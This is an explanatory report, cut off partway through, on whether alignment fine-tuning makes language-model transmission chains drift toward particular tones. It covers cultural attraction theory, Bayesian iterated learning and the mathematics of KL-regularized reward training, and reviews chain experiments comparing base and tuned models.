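# Alignment fine-tuning as a source of attractors in language-model transmission chains

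## What a transmission chain is and what alignment fine-tuning changes

Language models now summarize, rewrite and relay a good deal of what people read, and they often work from text that another model produced. Researchers study how this changes a text by using a transmission chain, in which each model receives only the previous model's output and passes on its own version. Over many steps the text often drifts toward a characteristic tone or stance. One suspected cause is alignment fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

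*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that starts with an angry online comment. The writer, a Vietnam veteran, accuses an opponent of making a false accusation and sneering at the writer's combat record, and ends with a string of insults. GPT-3.5, an assistant model from OpenAI, processed the comment 50 times, each time seeing only the latest version. When the model was instructed to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the chain ended in a composed note that breaks off a friendship because the other person will not apologize. The note keeps the grievance without most of the abuse, though the original comment had denied that there was any friendship. When the model was instructed to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended in a short essay on authentic connection, full of love and gratitude. When it was instructed to continue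 the text, the chain ended in a tribute to someone who has died.

All three chains moved away from rage, as we would expect if assistant training favors pleasant text. But the same model produced three quite different endings, and Perez and colleagues had no untuned version of GPT-3.5 to compare it with. The example is therefore consistent with the suspicion about tuning, but it can't separate the effect of tuning from other causes.

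### Bartlett's method and the idea of an attractor

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method in *Remembering* (1932) under the name "serial reproduction". One person's reconstruction from memory becomes what the next person sees, as *How memory biases affect information transmission* summarizes it. Bartlett wanted to know how culture changes. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprint from that book, he described stories and designs passing from person to person until they reach a "conventionalised" form, which differs between social groups. According to passages that Ost and Costall quote in *Misremembering Bartlett*, he used folk stories because they came from a society very unlike that of his subjects and had features he expected to change. They also quote his admission that experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation". His subjects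 wrote their versions alone, with no listener to keep interested, so the set-up may have caused some of the shortening.

Subjects in Bartlett's chains had to remember the story, whereas a model in a chain has the whole text in its input while it writes. Forgetting therefore does not explain why a detail disappears from a model's version.

The word "attractor" comes from cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber founded. Its proponents hold that people rebuild what they learn instead of simply copying it. People in one population often rebuild things in similar ways. As a result, according to *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, cultural traits converge on particular types, called attractors. A chain made of copies of one model is an extreme case, since every link has exactly the same tendencies.

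*What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) quotes Sperber's definition of an attractor as "an abstract, statistical construct" that does not pull on anything. Saying that a chain has an attractor therefore describes a pattern but does not explain its cause. Buskell also finds four meanings in the literature: a patterned way of transforming things, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that grows more frequent, and an equilibrium at which variants settle. One meaning can apply without another, since a population can transform things in a patterned way that never produces a cluster. Perez and colleagues use the equilibrium sense. They fit a line to the starting and final values of many chains to estimate an attractor's position (where chains end up) and its strength (how little the final values depend on the starting ones). In practice, an attractor in a model chain is a value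 or kind of text toward which chains move from many different starting points.

Two cautions from research on people also apply to language models. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* points out that the same mechanisms can copy some inputs faithfully and change others drastically. A polite text that passes through a chain unchanged may simply have started near the attractor. There can also be more than one attractor. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, people passed on information about the traits of their own group and another, and after ten generations the chains had gathered in four clusters. A chain's starting point strongly affected which cluster it reached.

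Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, put the model version into a formula. Fix a model $M$, an instruction $\rho$ and a decoding rule $d$, which is the procedure for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. Each text $s$ is then a draw from a distribution $T$ that depends only on the text before it:

$$s^{(t+1)} \sim T_{M,\rho,d}(\,\cdot \mid s^{(t)})$$

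Geng and colleagues' chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short loop when the model always chose the most probable word. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. So the "endpoint" of a chain is often a property, such as tone, that settles while the wording keeps changing.

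### From base model to tuned model

A model's weights are the numbers that its training sets. Training happens in stages, which outsiders can rarely inspect one by one. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or word pieces, teaches the model to predict text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a short further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little or no training to behave as an assistant.

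Alignment fine-tuning follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference optimization, it learns from comparisons between answers. The Olmo developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They then applied reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for answers that score well, for instance because a program can verify them. Safety tuning, which aims to prevent harmful, offensive or one-sided answers, usually happens in these same stages, through the examples and preferences that developers choose. The result is a tuned model, whose name often includes "Instruct" or "Chat".

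Alignment fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, took 16 answers to each prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's variety. Think, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, kept 38%. Nearly all of the loss in Think came at SFT, which removed 62% of the base model's variety, while Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data, since the SFT examples for Think came from only two other models. Versions that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to RL kept 93%.

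All these checkpoints descend from one base model, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training after pretraining. But it covers only a single step, and narrow output alone does not create an attractor. A model that copied its input word for word would show no variety, yet a chain of such models would pass on its starting text unchanged.

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining, so the base model was already trained on the kind of exchange that tuning teaches. If chains run with a base model like this one end close to where its tuned version's chains end, assistant-style data may still be the reason.

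### Tone, hedging and balance are different things

Descriptions of the drift often run together three properties that need separate measures.

Positivity is how favorable the emotional tone of a text is. Perez and colleagues measure it with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of sentiment ratings and combines the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. They score toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) separately, with a classifier. Hedging is wording that lowers the commitment or certainty of a claim, like "might" or "some evidence suggests". Balanced framing means presenting several sides of a disputed question without endorsing one.

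In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured all three properties in chains of 100 steps and found that they did not change in the same way. At each step, they instructed Gemini 3.0 Flash, a tuned model from Google, to share the important parts with the next AI agent. To test certainty, they wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had converged to about 4.4.

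Balance, by contrast, declined. A text about data privacy began with three perspectives, of which an average of 0.91 remained. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Yet the texts hardly took sides, with average advocacy rising only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. A text can evidently lose its balance without becoming partisan, and moderate hedging does not guarantee that it still includes opposing views. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested no base model, so these results do not show that tuning is responsible.

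"Safe" is too vague a description of a tuned chain's expected endpoint, because it covers both a neutral tone, around 0 on the positivity scale, and a warm one, somewhere near 1. A single attractor cannot sit at both values, and a theory that accepts either rules out very little, because they imply opposite things about particular texts. If the attractor is neutral, a joyful message should become less positive and a flat one should stay flat. If it is positive, the joyful message should stay joyful and the flat one should become warmer.

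In the Gemini chains, joyful posts about a new job still scored 6.81 out of 7 for positive emotion after 100 steps. But in a separate set of five posts on the same subject, all mildly to clearly positive at the start, every post moved down toward the midpoint of 4, and one passed it to reach 3.01. Perez and colleagues likewise found that positivity split into two groups in chains of Meta's Llama 3 models. There may be several attractors for tone, in which case explaining the drift would require identifying which texts move toward which attractor.

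### Four explanations of an endpoint

Geng and colleagues' formula helps show where a cause could lie. Pretraining and alignment fine-tuning together produce the model $M$. The instruction $\rho$ acts at every step. Researchers observe the chain only through the measuring tool, which is not part of the chain.

Attractors may come from alignment fine-tuning, because developers train assistants to prefer some kinds of answer and a chain applies that preference repeatedly. They may also come from pretraining data, if the text the base model learned from already contains the tendency. A small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) shows how the two can interact. Across ten essays, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 features of Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and four em dashes. The Instruct version produced 5 Markdown features and no em dashes, while an OpenAI model used about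 14 em dashes per thousand words. *The Last Fingerprint* concludes that tuning can amplify or suppress a habit from pretraining. The Markdown counts make suppression plausible, but the evidence for amplification is weaker because four dashes are very few and the comparison includes no OpenAI base model.

The instruction is a serious alternative to fine-tuning as an explanation for attractors. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* stresses that the causes behind an attractor include circumstances outside the mind as well as psychology, and an instruction is such a circumstance for a model. The three endings of the Vietnam comment suggest that the instruction matters, as does an angry post about leaving a job in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments. After 100 steps with the same instruction, 94% of the versions were still angry. After one further step with a different instruction,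 to share the text with a human reader, the figure fell to 59%, and 37% now read as hopeful.

The measuring tool can also make a drift appear where there is none, or hide a real one. The tribute to the dead person contains "hope", "love" and "kindness", so a word-list scorer would probably rate it as very positive, though its subject is grief. Two measures can also move in opposite directions on the same texts. In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison on creative writing, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

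The most direct test of what alignment fine-tuning changes is to run a base model and its fine-tuned version in separate chains with the same starting texts, instruction and decoding rule.

| If the main cause is | the base and tuned chains should | and a further check is whether |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fine-tuning | end in different places, or differ in how completely they forget their starting texts | the difference appears at a particular training stage and holds under several instructions |
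| Pretraining data | end in about the same place with about the same strength | models with different pretraining data end apart even after similar tuning |
| The instruction | end close together, and both shift in the same direction when the instruction changes | a new instruction moves the endpoint more than a new model does |
| The measuring tool | differ or agree depending on the scorer | human readers fail to notice the drift |

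Results will probably be mixed. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that mentioning a human reader brings out the model's training to be helpful. If so, the jump from anger to hope depends on both the instruction and the fine-tuning, and a base model should show a much smaller jump under the same change of instruction.

The test is also hard to run fairly. A base model asked to rephrase a text may instead continue the request as if it were the opening of a web page, so a difference in tone between the models could reflect a failure to do the task. Asking both models to continue the text avoids this problem, since base models do that anyway. But Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction under looser instructions, so a result for continuation may not hold for rephrasing. Decoding settings can also make the comparison unfair. Karouzos and colleagues used the same sampling temperature, which controls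 how random the choice of words is, for all their checkpoints, although the recommended value for the base model was higher.

### Frozen chains and retraining loops

In all the chains above, the models are frozen, so their weights stay the same and only the text changes. In a retraining loop, developers instead train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, use the new model to write the next batch of training text, and repeat. Perez and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and others in which such loops sometimes collapsed toward the most likely outputs while rarer ones disappeared. This can happen without any bias toward pleasant text, because each model learns from a limited sample that misses some rare outputs, and the next model has no way to recover them.

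Drift in a chain leaves a frozen model unchanged, so the model will treat a fresh angry comment just as it treated the last one, however many chains have run in between. In a retraining loop, the loss is in the later models' weights and affects everything they write. Collapse in retraining loops is therefore not evidence about tuning in frozen chains.

Outside experiments, the two processes mix. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think consisted of about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, which amounts to one round of retraining on model output within ordinary alignment fine-tuning. If text from tuned models ends up on web pages that developers collect for pretraining, a later base model can pick up an assistant's tone before it is tuned.

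## How a small training effect can decide where a chain ends

Alignment fine-tuning may change a model's behavior too slightly to detect by comparing a few hundred single answers. In a transmission chain, this change acts at every step, and over many steps it can determine where most texts end up. Research on the evolution of language provides the mathematics for calculating how far the texts move.

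### Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their prior

In iterated learning, each learner infers something from the previous learner's output and then produces the material from which the next one learns. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain goes if all the learners follow Bayes' rule. (Retraining loops are a separate application, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, have tested.)

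A learner starts from data $d$, such as a handful of sentences, and considers hypotheses $h$ about the language behind them. Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a posterior probability:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The prior $P(h)$ is how readily the learner adopts $h$ before seeing any data. $P(d\mid h)$ is how likely the data are if $h$ is right, and $P(d)$ is the average of that likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior, so it adopts one with a posterior probability of 0.7 in 70% of cases. It uses the adopted language to produce data for the next learner.

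Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability of each hypothesis happens to equal its prior. The data then have probability $P(d)$, and the chance that the next learner adopts $h$ is

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

The prior is therefore a distribution that the chain leaves unchanged. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, it has only one such distribution and approaches it from every starting point. The prior influences the chain at every step, including those after the first, where the original data no longer enter.

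Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages, A and B, that differ in whether a word applies to half of the objects. The learners' prior for A is 60%. Each learner sees one object and whether the previous speaker used the word for it, with a 5% chance of a mistake. Whichever language the first learner speaks, the chance that a later learner speaks A soon settles at 60%.

If learners instead always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, Griffiths and Kalish's formula puts A at about 95% with the same numbers. The figure is this high because half of the objects reveal nothing about the language, and a learner who sees one of these always adopts A, whereas a sampling learner would adopt it 60% of the time. Any prior for A between 50% and 95% leads to the same endpoint, so we can infer from the endpoint which language the learners favor but not how strongly. *Innateness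 and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) also showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases.

### Reading a model's prior from its chains

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the convergence result to measure a model's prior. In one task they told GPT-4 (a tuned OpenAI model) a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 answered again without seeing its earlier answers. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a sampling temperature of 1. If GPT-4 samples from its posterior, the last answers in the chains are samples from its prior.

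For everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times, the most common final answers matched those from earlier chains of people. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the priors they recovered for cause and effect predicted separate judgments by GPT-4. When a cause prevented an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's judgments, compared with 0.72 for a flat prior. When a cause produced an effect, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.86 for the recovered priors and 0.85 for the flat prior.

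The most surprising result came from a coin-flipping task. GPT-4 received the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The program then used the predicted proportion to generate ten new flips for the next step. After 12 steps, most predictions were close to 0 or 100, consistent with a prior that nearly all coins are completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* A model that just repeats the proportion it has seen would predict 30 heads in 100 flips after seeing three in ten. The next ten flips vary by chance, and the prediction follows them up or down. Once all ten flips come up heads, the model predicts 100 heads and the chain can never leave that value. The same happens with tails. Chains of this model therefore collect at both extremes, even though the model has no expectation about coins.

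However, the endpoint of such a chain depends on its start. A chain that begins with three heads in ten has a 30% chance of ending at all heads, and one that begins with eight has an 80% chance. A chain of samplers would end in the same distribution from either start. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads for six tuned models, also at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini's endpoints depended on the start almost exactly as expected from repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, but none of these distributions was U-shaped. The two Claude models' distributions centered on 50% heads, and Llama's leaned toward low values. On the lifespan task, the starting point did not affect where any model's chains ended.

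GPT-4o's coin chains always ended at 100% heads because of one small exception in how it made predictions. It mostly repeated the proportion of heads it was given, but it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads. Anyone who took the endpoint for GPT-4o's prior would conclude that it expects every coin to land heads every time.

A chain whose end doesn't depend on its start does not necessarily reveal a prior. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its U-shaped result remains open to either explanation, though the lifespan results look more secure. Neither study isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because neither includes a base model. Even a correct estimate of GPT-4's prior would reflect both pretraining and alignment fine-tuning.

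Another difference from these experiments is that no program draws fresh data between the steps of a rewriting chain. Where the chain ends therefore depends entirely on how often the model turns one kind of text into another, so we need to know how tuning changes those rates.

### What reward training does to a single step

In reward training, developers give an answer $y$ to an input $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and train the model to earn a high average score. They usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reference is usually the model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced, and that without the penalty training can collapse onto a few answers that exploit errors in the scoring. Write $\pi$ for the trained model's answer probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. Training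 then tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Replace $r$ in the objective with $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect the terms, which gives

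$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice.

Ideal reward training thus multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A reward advantage of only about $0.69\beta$, or 0.07 points if $\beta$ is 0.1, doubles the odds of one answer against another. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

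*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the analogy describes one update during training. It does not imply that a chain of tuned models will return to the reference model's distribution, because the tuned model generates the text at every step.

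### From one step to the endpoint

Let $K(x,y)$ be the probability that the base model turns text $x$ into text $y$, and let $p$ be the distribution that its chains reach in the long run. Assume that the base chain is reversible, which means that in the long run it goes from $x$ to $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$:

$$p(x)K(x,y)=p(y)K(y,x)$$

Now suppose that tuning multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by a weight $w(y)$, whatever the input was. The tuned model's transitions are

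$$K_w(x,y)=\frac{K(x,y)\,w(y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y K(x,y)\,w(y).$$

The tuned chain's long-run distribution is then proportional to $p(x)w(x)Z(x)$. The proof takes two lines:

$$p(x)w(x)Z(x)\,K_w(x,y)=p(x)K(x,y)\,w(x)w(y)$$

$$=p(y)K(y,x)\,w(y)w(x)=p(y)w(y)Z(y)\,K_w(y,x)$$

Movement from $x$ to $y$ balances movement from $y$ to $x$, so the distribution does not change. $Z(x)$ is the average weight of the outputs that the base model produces from $x$. A text is therefore common at the endpoint if tuning favors both the text and the versions the model is likely to rewrite it into.

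This report's derivation for rewriting chains is close to two published results. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, proved that a reversible pretrained model stays reversible after ideal reward training if the reward for a step is the quality of the new state minus the quality of the old one. Their expression for the endpoint counts this quality once, but their assumption requires counting it twice. With that correction, the expression agrees with the formula above, and their conclusion about reversibility does not change. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, derived a quantity that combines $w$ and $Z$ in the same way for a model choosing the next stage of a task.

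In this example, each text is either neutral or committed. At each step, the base model switches a text to the other kind with probability 0.10, so in the long run half of its texts are neutral. Tuning then doubles the weight of neutral outputs.

From a committed text, the weights are $0.10\times2=0.20$ for turning neutral and 0.90 for staying committed. They add up to 1.10, so the text turns neutral with probability $0.20/1.10$, or 18%, instead of 10%. From a neutral text, the weights are $0.90\times2=1.80$ for staying neutral and 0.10 for turning committed, so its chance of turning committed falls from 10% to 5.3%. The endpoint formula gives $0.5\times2\times1.90=1.90$ for neutral and $0.5\times1\times1.10=0.55$ for committed, so the neutral share is $1.90/2.45$, or about 78%.

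When tuning makes committed texts turn neutral eight percentage points more often, the final share of neutral texts rises by 28 points. Neutral texts end up 3.5 times as common as committed ones, although tuning only doubled their weight, because tuning both turns more committed texts neutral and keeps more neutral texts from becoming committed. The neutral share levels off at 78% because some neutral texts still become committed at every step.

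Griffiths and Kalish also give the speed of a two-state chain. Its distance from the endpoint shrinks at each step by a factor of one minus the two switching probabilities. Here the factor is $1-0.182-0.053=0.766$, which halves the distance in 2.6 steps. The endpoint and the speed respond very differently to how faithfully the base model copies:

| Base model's switching rate | Tuned model: committed to neutral | Tuned model: neutral to committed | Long-run neutral share | Steps to halve the distance | Neutral share after 10 steps, all committed at the start |
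|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ignores its input) | 67% | 33% | 67% | reaches it in one step | 67% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 5.3% | 78% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 80% | 28 | 18% |

The tuned model in the last row copies most faithfully and has the most neutral endpoint of the three, but after ten steps only 18% of its texts are neutral. A researcher who stopped there might report a faithful model with little bias. Single-step tests could miss the bias too, because they would need about 2,400 committed texts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

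### Reversibility and the sorting of texts

A chain with only two kinds of text is always reversible, because in the long run it must leave each kind as often as it enters it. With three or more kinds, a chain can cycle in one direction. Suppose a base model always turns a plea into a complaint, a complaint into a joke and a joke into a plea. Doubling the weight of jokes changes nothing, because each kind of text has only one possible successor. Jokes remain a third of the total, but the formula would put them at 40%.

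*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, its versions began to repeat with a fixed period. Changing the sampling settings or alternating between prompts or models disturbed these cycles only slightly. A loop between two sentences, like the "begin" and "start" loop that Geng and colleagues observed, satisfies reversibility, but the chain keeps alternating, so the formula describes only its average over time. The chain's tone may still be stable if both sentences have the same tone.

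The best evidence for reversibility comes from *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. Its roughly 20,000 answers included 645 different words. In a reversible chain, multiplying the step probabilities around any closed loop must give the same result in both directions. The two results agreed within sampling error for the 140 three-word loops they checked. In a second system, which proposed formulas to fit data, a single ranking of the formulas accounted well for the balance between forward and backward steps, with a correlation of 0.92.

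Both systems used tuned models, but the derivation needs a reversible base model. If tuning applies a fixed weight to each output, the weights cancel around any loop, so a reversible tuned model implies a reversible base model. Without that assumption, evidence from tuned models does not show that the base model is reversible. Words and formulas are also very different from opinions. Song and colleagues built another system to show that reversibility can fail.

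The two-state example also treats all committed texts alike. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's Gemini chains, very joyful posts about a new job stayed joyful, while milder ones drifted toward the middle. If strongly and mildly committed texts differ that much, a chain's future depends on how committed its current text is, and two switching rates cannot describe it.

### One fixed weight for every input

Reward training scores an answer together with its input, so the weight it gives an output may depend on both. For example, a good paraphrase has to be faithful to the original. Suppose that tuning doubles the weight of outputs that keep the input's stance, instead of the weight of neutral outputs. With a base switching rate of 0.10, both switching rates fall to 5.3%. The endpoint stays at 50% neutral, but the chain takes 6.2 steps to halve its distance from that endpoint, compared with 3.1 for the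 base model. This tuning would weaken the attractor without moving it.

Song and Zhu tested the difference between the two kinds of reward. They took Qwen3.5-9B, which its developer had already tuned, and trained it further to choose the next of eight safety tests. The reward depended only on which test it chose. The formula for ideal reward training, applied to the model's original choices, predicted the changes with a correlation of 0.76. In a similar task with 12 steps of physics reasoning, the correlation was 0.89. When Song and Zhu added rewards for particular moves from one test to another, training still raised the average reward, but a measure of how well a single ranking of the tests explained the moves fell from 0.78 to 0.46.

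This experiment does isolate the effect of reward training, because it compares the same model before and after. It also gives reason to doubt that a weight learned in one setting holds in another. Training on the safety tests had a smaller effect when the researchers reworded the task, and almost none on the physics task. A preference learned from answering questions may likewise be weaker or absent when the model rewrites someone else's text.

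Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning makes a model's answers less varied. That alone could shift where a chain ends, even if tuning adds no preference for neutral text. Suppose a base model turns committed texts neutral 30% of the time and neutral texts committed 20% of the time, so that 60% of long chains end neutral. Squaring each probability and rescaling makes the model's choices more predictable. The rates fall to 15.5% and 5.9%, and the neutral share rises to 73%. The base model already had a slight tendency toward neutral text, and narrowing its answers exaggerates it, much as learners who always choose their best guess exaggerate their prior.

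The odds of a neutral output after a single step can distinguish a fixed weight from narrowing. A fixed weight of 2 doubles these odds for every input. In the worked example, they rise from 1:9 to 2:9 for committed inputs and from 9:1 to 18:1 for neutral ones. Narrowing raises the odds for neutral inputs, from 4:1 to 16:1, but lowers them for committed inputs, from 3:7 to 9:49. A comparison of a base model with its tuned version should therefore report transitions from each kind of input separately, as well as the endpoint.

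Outside experiments, a text may pass through several different models. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes simulations by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with different biases shared a chain and the stronger biases dominated. The result is less extreme in the worked example, where 65% of texts end neutral if each step uses the base or the tuned model at random. That is about halfway between the shares the two models reach on their own.

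### Incomplete training, and the missing reward

Real training only approximates the ideal solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that PPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples answers and adjusts the model in small steps. Developers stop after a limited number of these steps. In Song and Zhu's main experiments, the exponent $r/\beta$ reached only about a third of its ideal size. Eight times as much training per round, or a much higher KL penalty, brought it close to the ideal. With the same shortfall, the intended weight of 2 in the worked example would become 1.26, and the neutral share would be 60% instead of 78%.

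Training can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark an answer only as valid or invalid. Ideally, training would keep all the valid answers in the base model's proportions. But an actual network may be unable to represent that distribution, and with a small $\beta$ training then tends to concentrate on a few valid answers. The argument is qualitative and illustrated with a toy model. If it holds for large models, a chain could become narrower than one would expect from the rewards alone.

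SFT fits the formula even less well, since it normally has no explicit reward. Tan and Hong treat it as training on a reward implied by the dataset, a strong simplification that makes the mathematics easier. The poor fit matters because the reference model has usually been through SFT already, so the formula describes only the change from the SFT model to the final one. In the Olmo 3 Think models, almost all of the lost variety disappeared before that change.

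The weight of 2 in the example is an assumption, and the theory cannot show that real tuning rewards neutral text at all. If tuning doubled the weight of committed outputs instead, the same calculation would leave only 22% of texts neutral. A reward for warmth or outrage would work the same way. Estimating the actual weight requires measuring a base model and its tuned version on the same texts, and few researchers have run such pairs in chains.

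## Chain experiments that compare base and tuned models

Only one published experiment appears to have run base models and their tuned versions through the same kind of transmission chain. It is a small part of the telephone-game study by Perez and colleagues, and its result fits poorly with the idea that assistant training makes chains drift toward pleasant text, because chains ended at about the same toxicity and positivity with and without tuning. Tuning did change the length and reading difficulty of the texts that chains ended on, and how strongly their final toxicity depended on the toxicity of the starting texts.

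### Six tuned models and 20 starting texts

The main experiment used only tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Perez and colleagues started the chains from 20 human-written texts. Five were social media comments ranging from harmless to very toxic, five were scientific abstracts ranging from easy to hard, and ten were news articles, half selected to vary in positivity and half in length. For each model and task, they ran five 50-step chains per text with different random seeds, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

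As with the Vietnam veteran's comment, the models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, listed from least to most freedom. In a continue chain, each model passed on only its continuation, so the original content could disappear within a few steps even if every model performed the task well.

Perez and colleagues measured positivity, toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 1), difficulty, and length in characters. They measured difficulty with the Gunning fog index, which rises with sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables. The index roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs.

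The long chains revealed changes that a single step would have missed. Difficulty stayed about the same after one step and then changed greatly. For one starting text in the take-inspiration task, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. A developer who compared only single answers to this text would have picked the more toxic model for a long chain.

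### How to calculate an attractor's position and strength

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the value in the starting text against the value after 50 steps and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}$$

The slope $s$ shows how much of the starting value survives. If the final text started another chain of 50 steps, the same line would predict where that chain ends, and so on. When $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the predictions approach the one value that the line leaves unchanged. That value is the attractor's position:

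$$\text{position}=\frac{I}{1-s}$$

The attractor's strength is $1-|s|$, where $s$ is the slope. A strength of 1 means the start has no influence on the end, and a strength of 0 means there is no attraction.

Suppose the line for positivity over 50 steps is final = 0.60 + 0.20 × initial. An angry text that starts at −0.80 ends at 0.44, and a cheerful text that starts at 0.90 ends at 0.78. After another 50 steps they would be at 0.69 and 0.76. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and its position is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The angry text covers 80% of the distance to the attractor in its first 50 steps but does not reach it. The position is therefore a forecast, which any given chain may not have reached.

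As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten steps and compared its predictions with the texts after 50 steps. The texts had moved in the predicted direction. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense.

The method is less reliable for comparing base and tuned models when attraction is weak, because small errors in the line then cause large errors in the estimated position. At a strength of 0.9, an error of 0.02 in the intercept shifts the estimated position by about 0.02, but at a strength of 0.1 it shifts it by 0.2. Length had the weakest attraction of the four properties, so its positions are the least certain.

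Strength has the opposite problem, because it can barely separate two chains even when one converges twice as fast as the other. After 50 steps, a chain that halves its distance from the attractor every ten steps has a strength of 0.97, and one that halves it every five steps has a strength of 0.999.

A single line also cannot describe two clusters. If half the texts end at 0.9 and half at −0.9, regardless of where they started, the fitted line is flat at 0. This would count as a perfect attractor at a neutral tone, even though none of the final texts is neutral. Final positivity did split into two groups for both Llama 3 models, and the larger model is one of the two in the base comparison.

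### Freer instructions and higher temperatures

The instruction strongly affected how much of the start survived. On average over models and properties, Perez and colleagues estimated that attraction was 0.22 to 0.42 stronger in continue chains than in rephrase chains, with take inspiration in between. (These ranges, and those below, are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.)

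The instruction also moved the endpoint for tone. Compared with "rephrase", "take inspiration" raised the position for positivity by 0.11 to 0.47, and "continue" raised it by 0.09 to 0.45.

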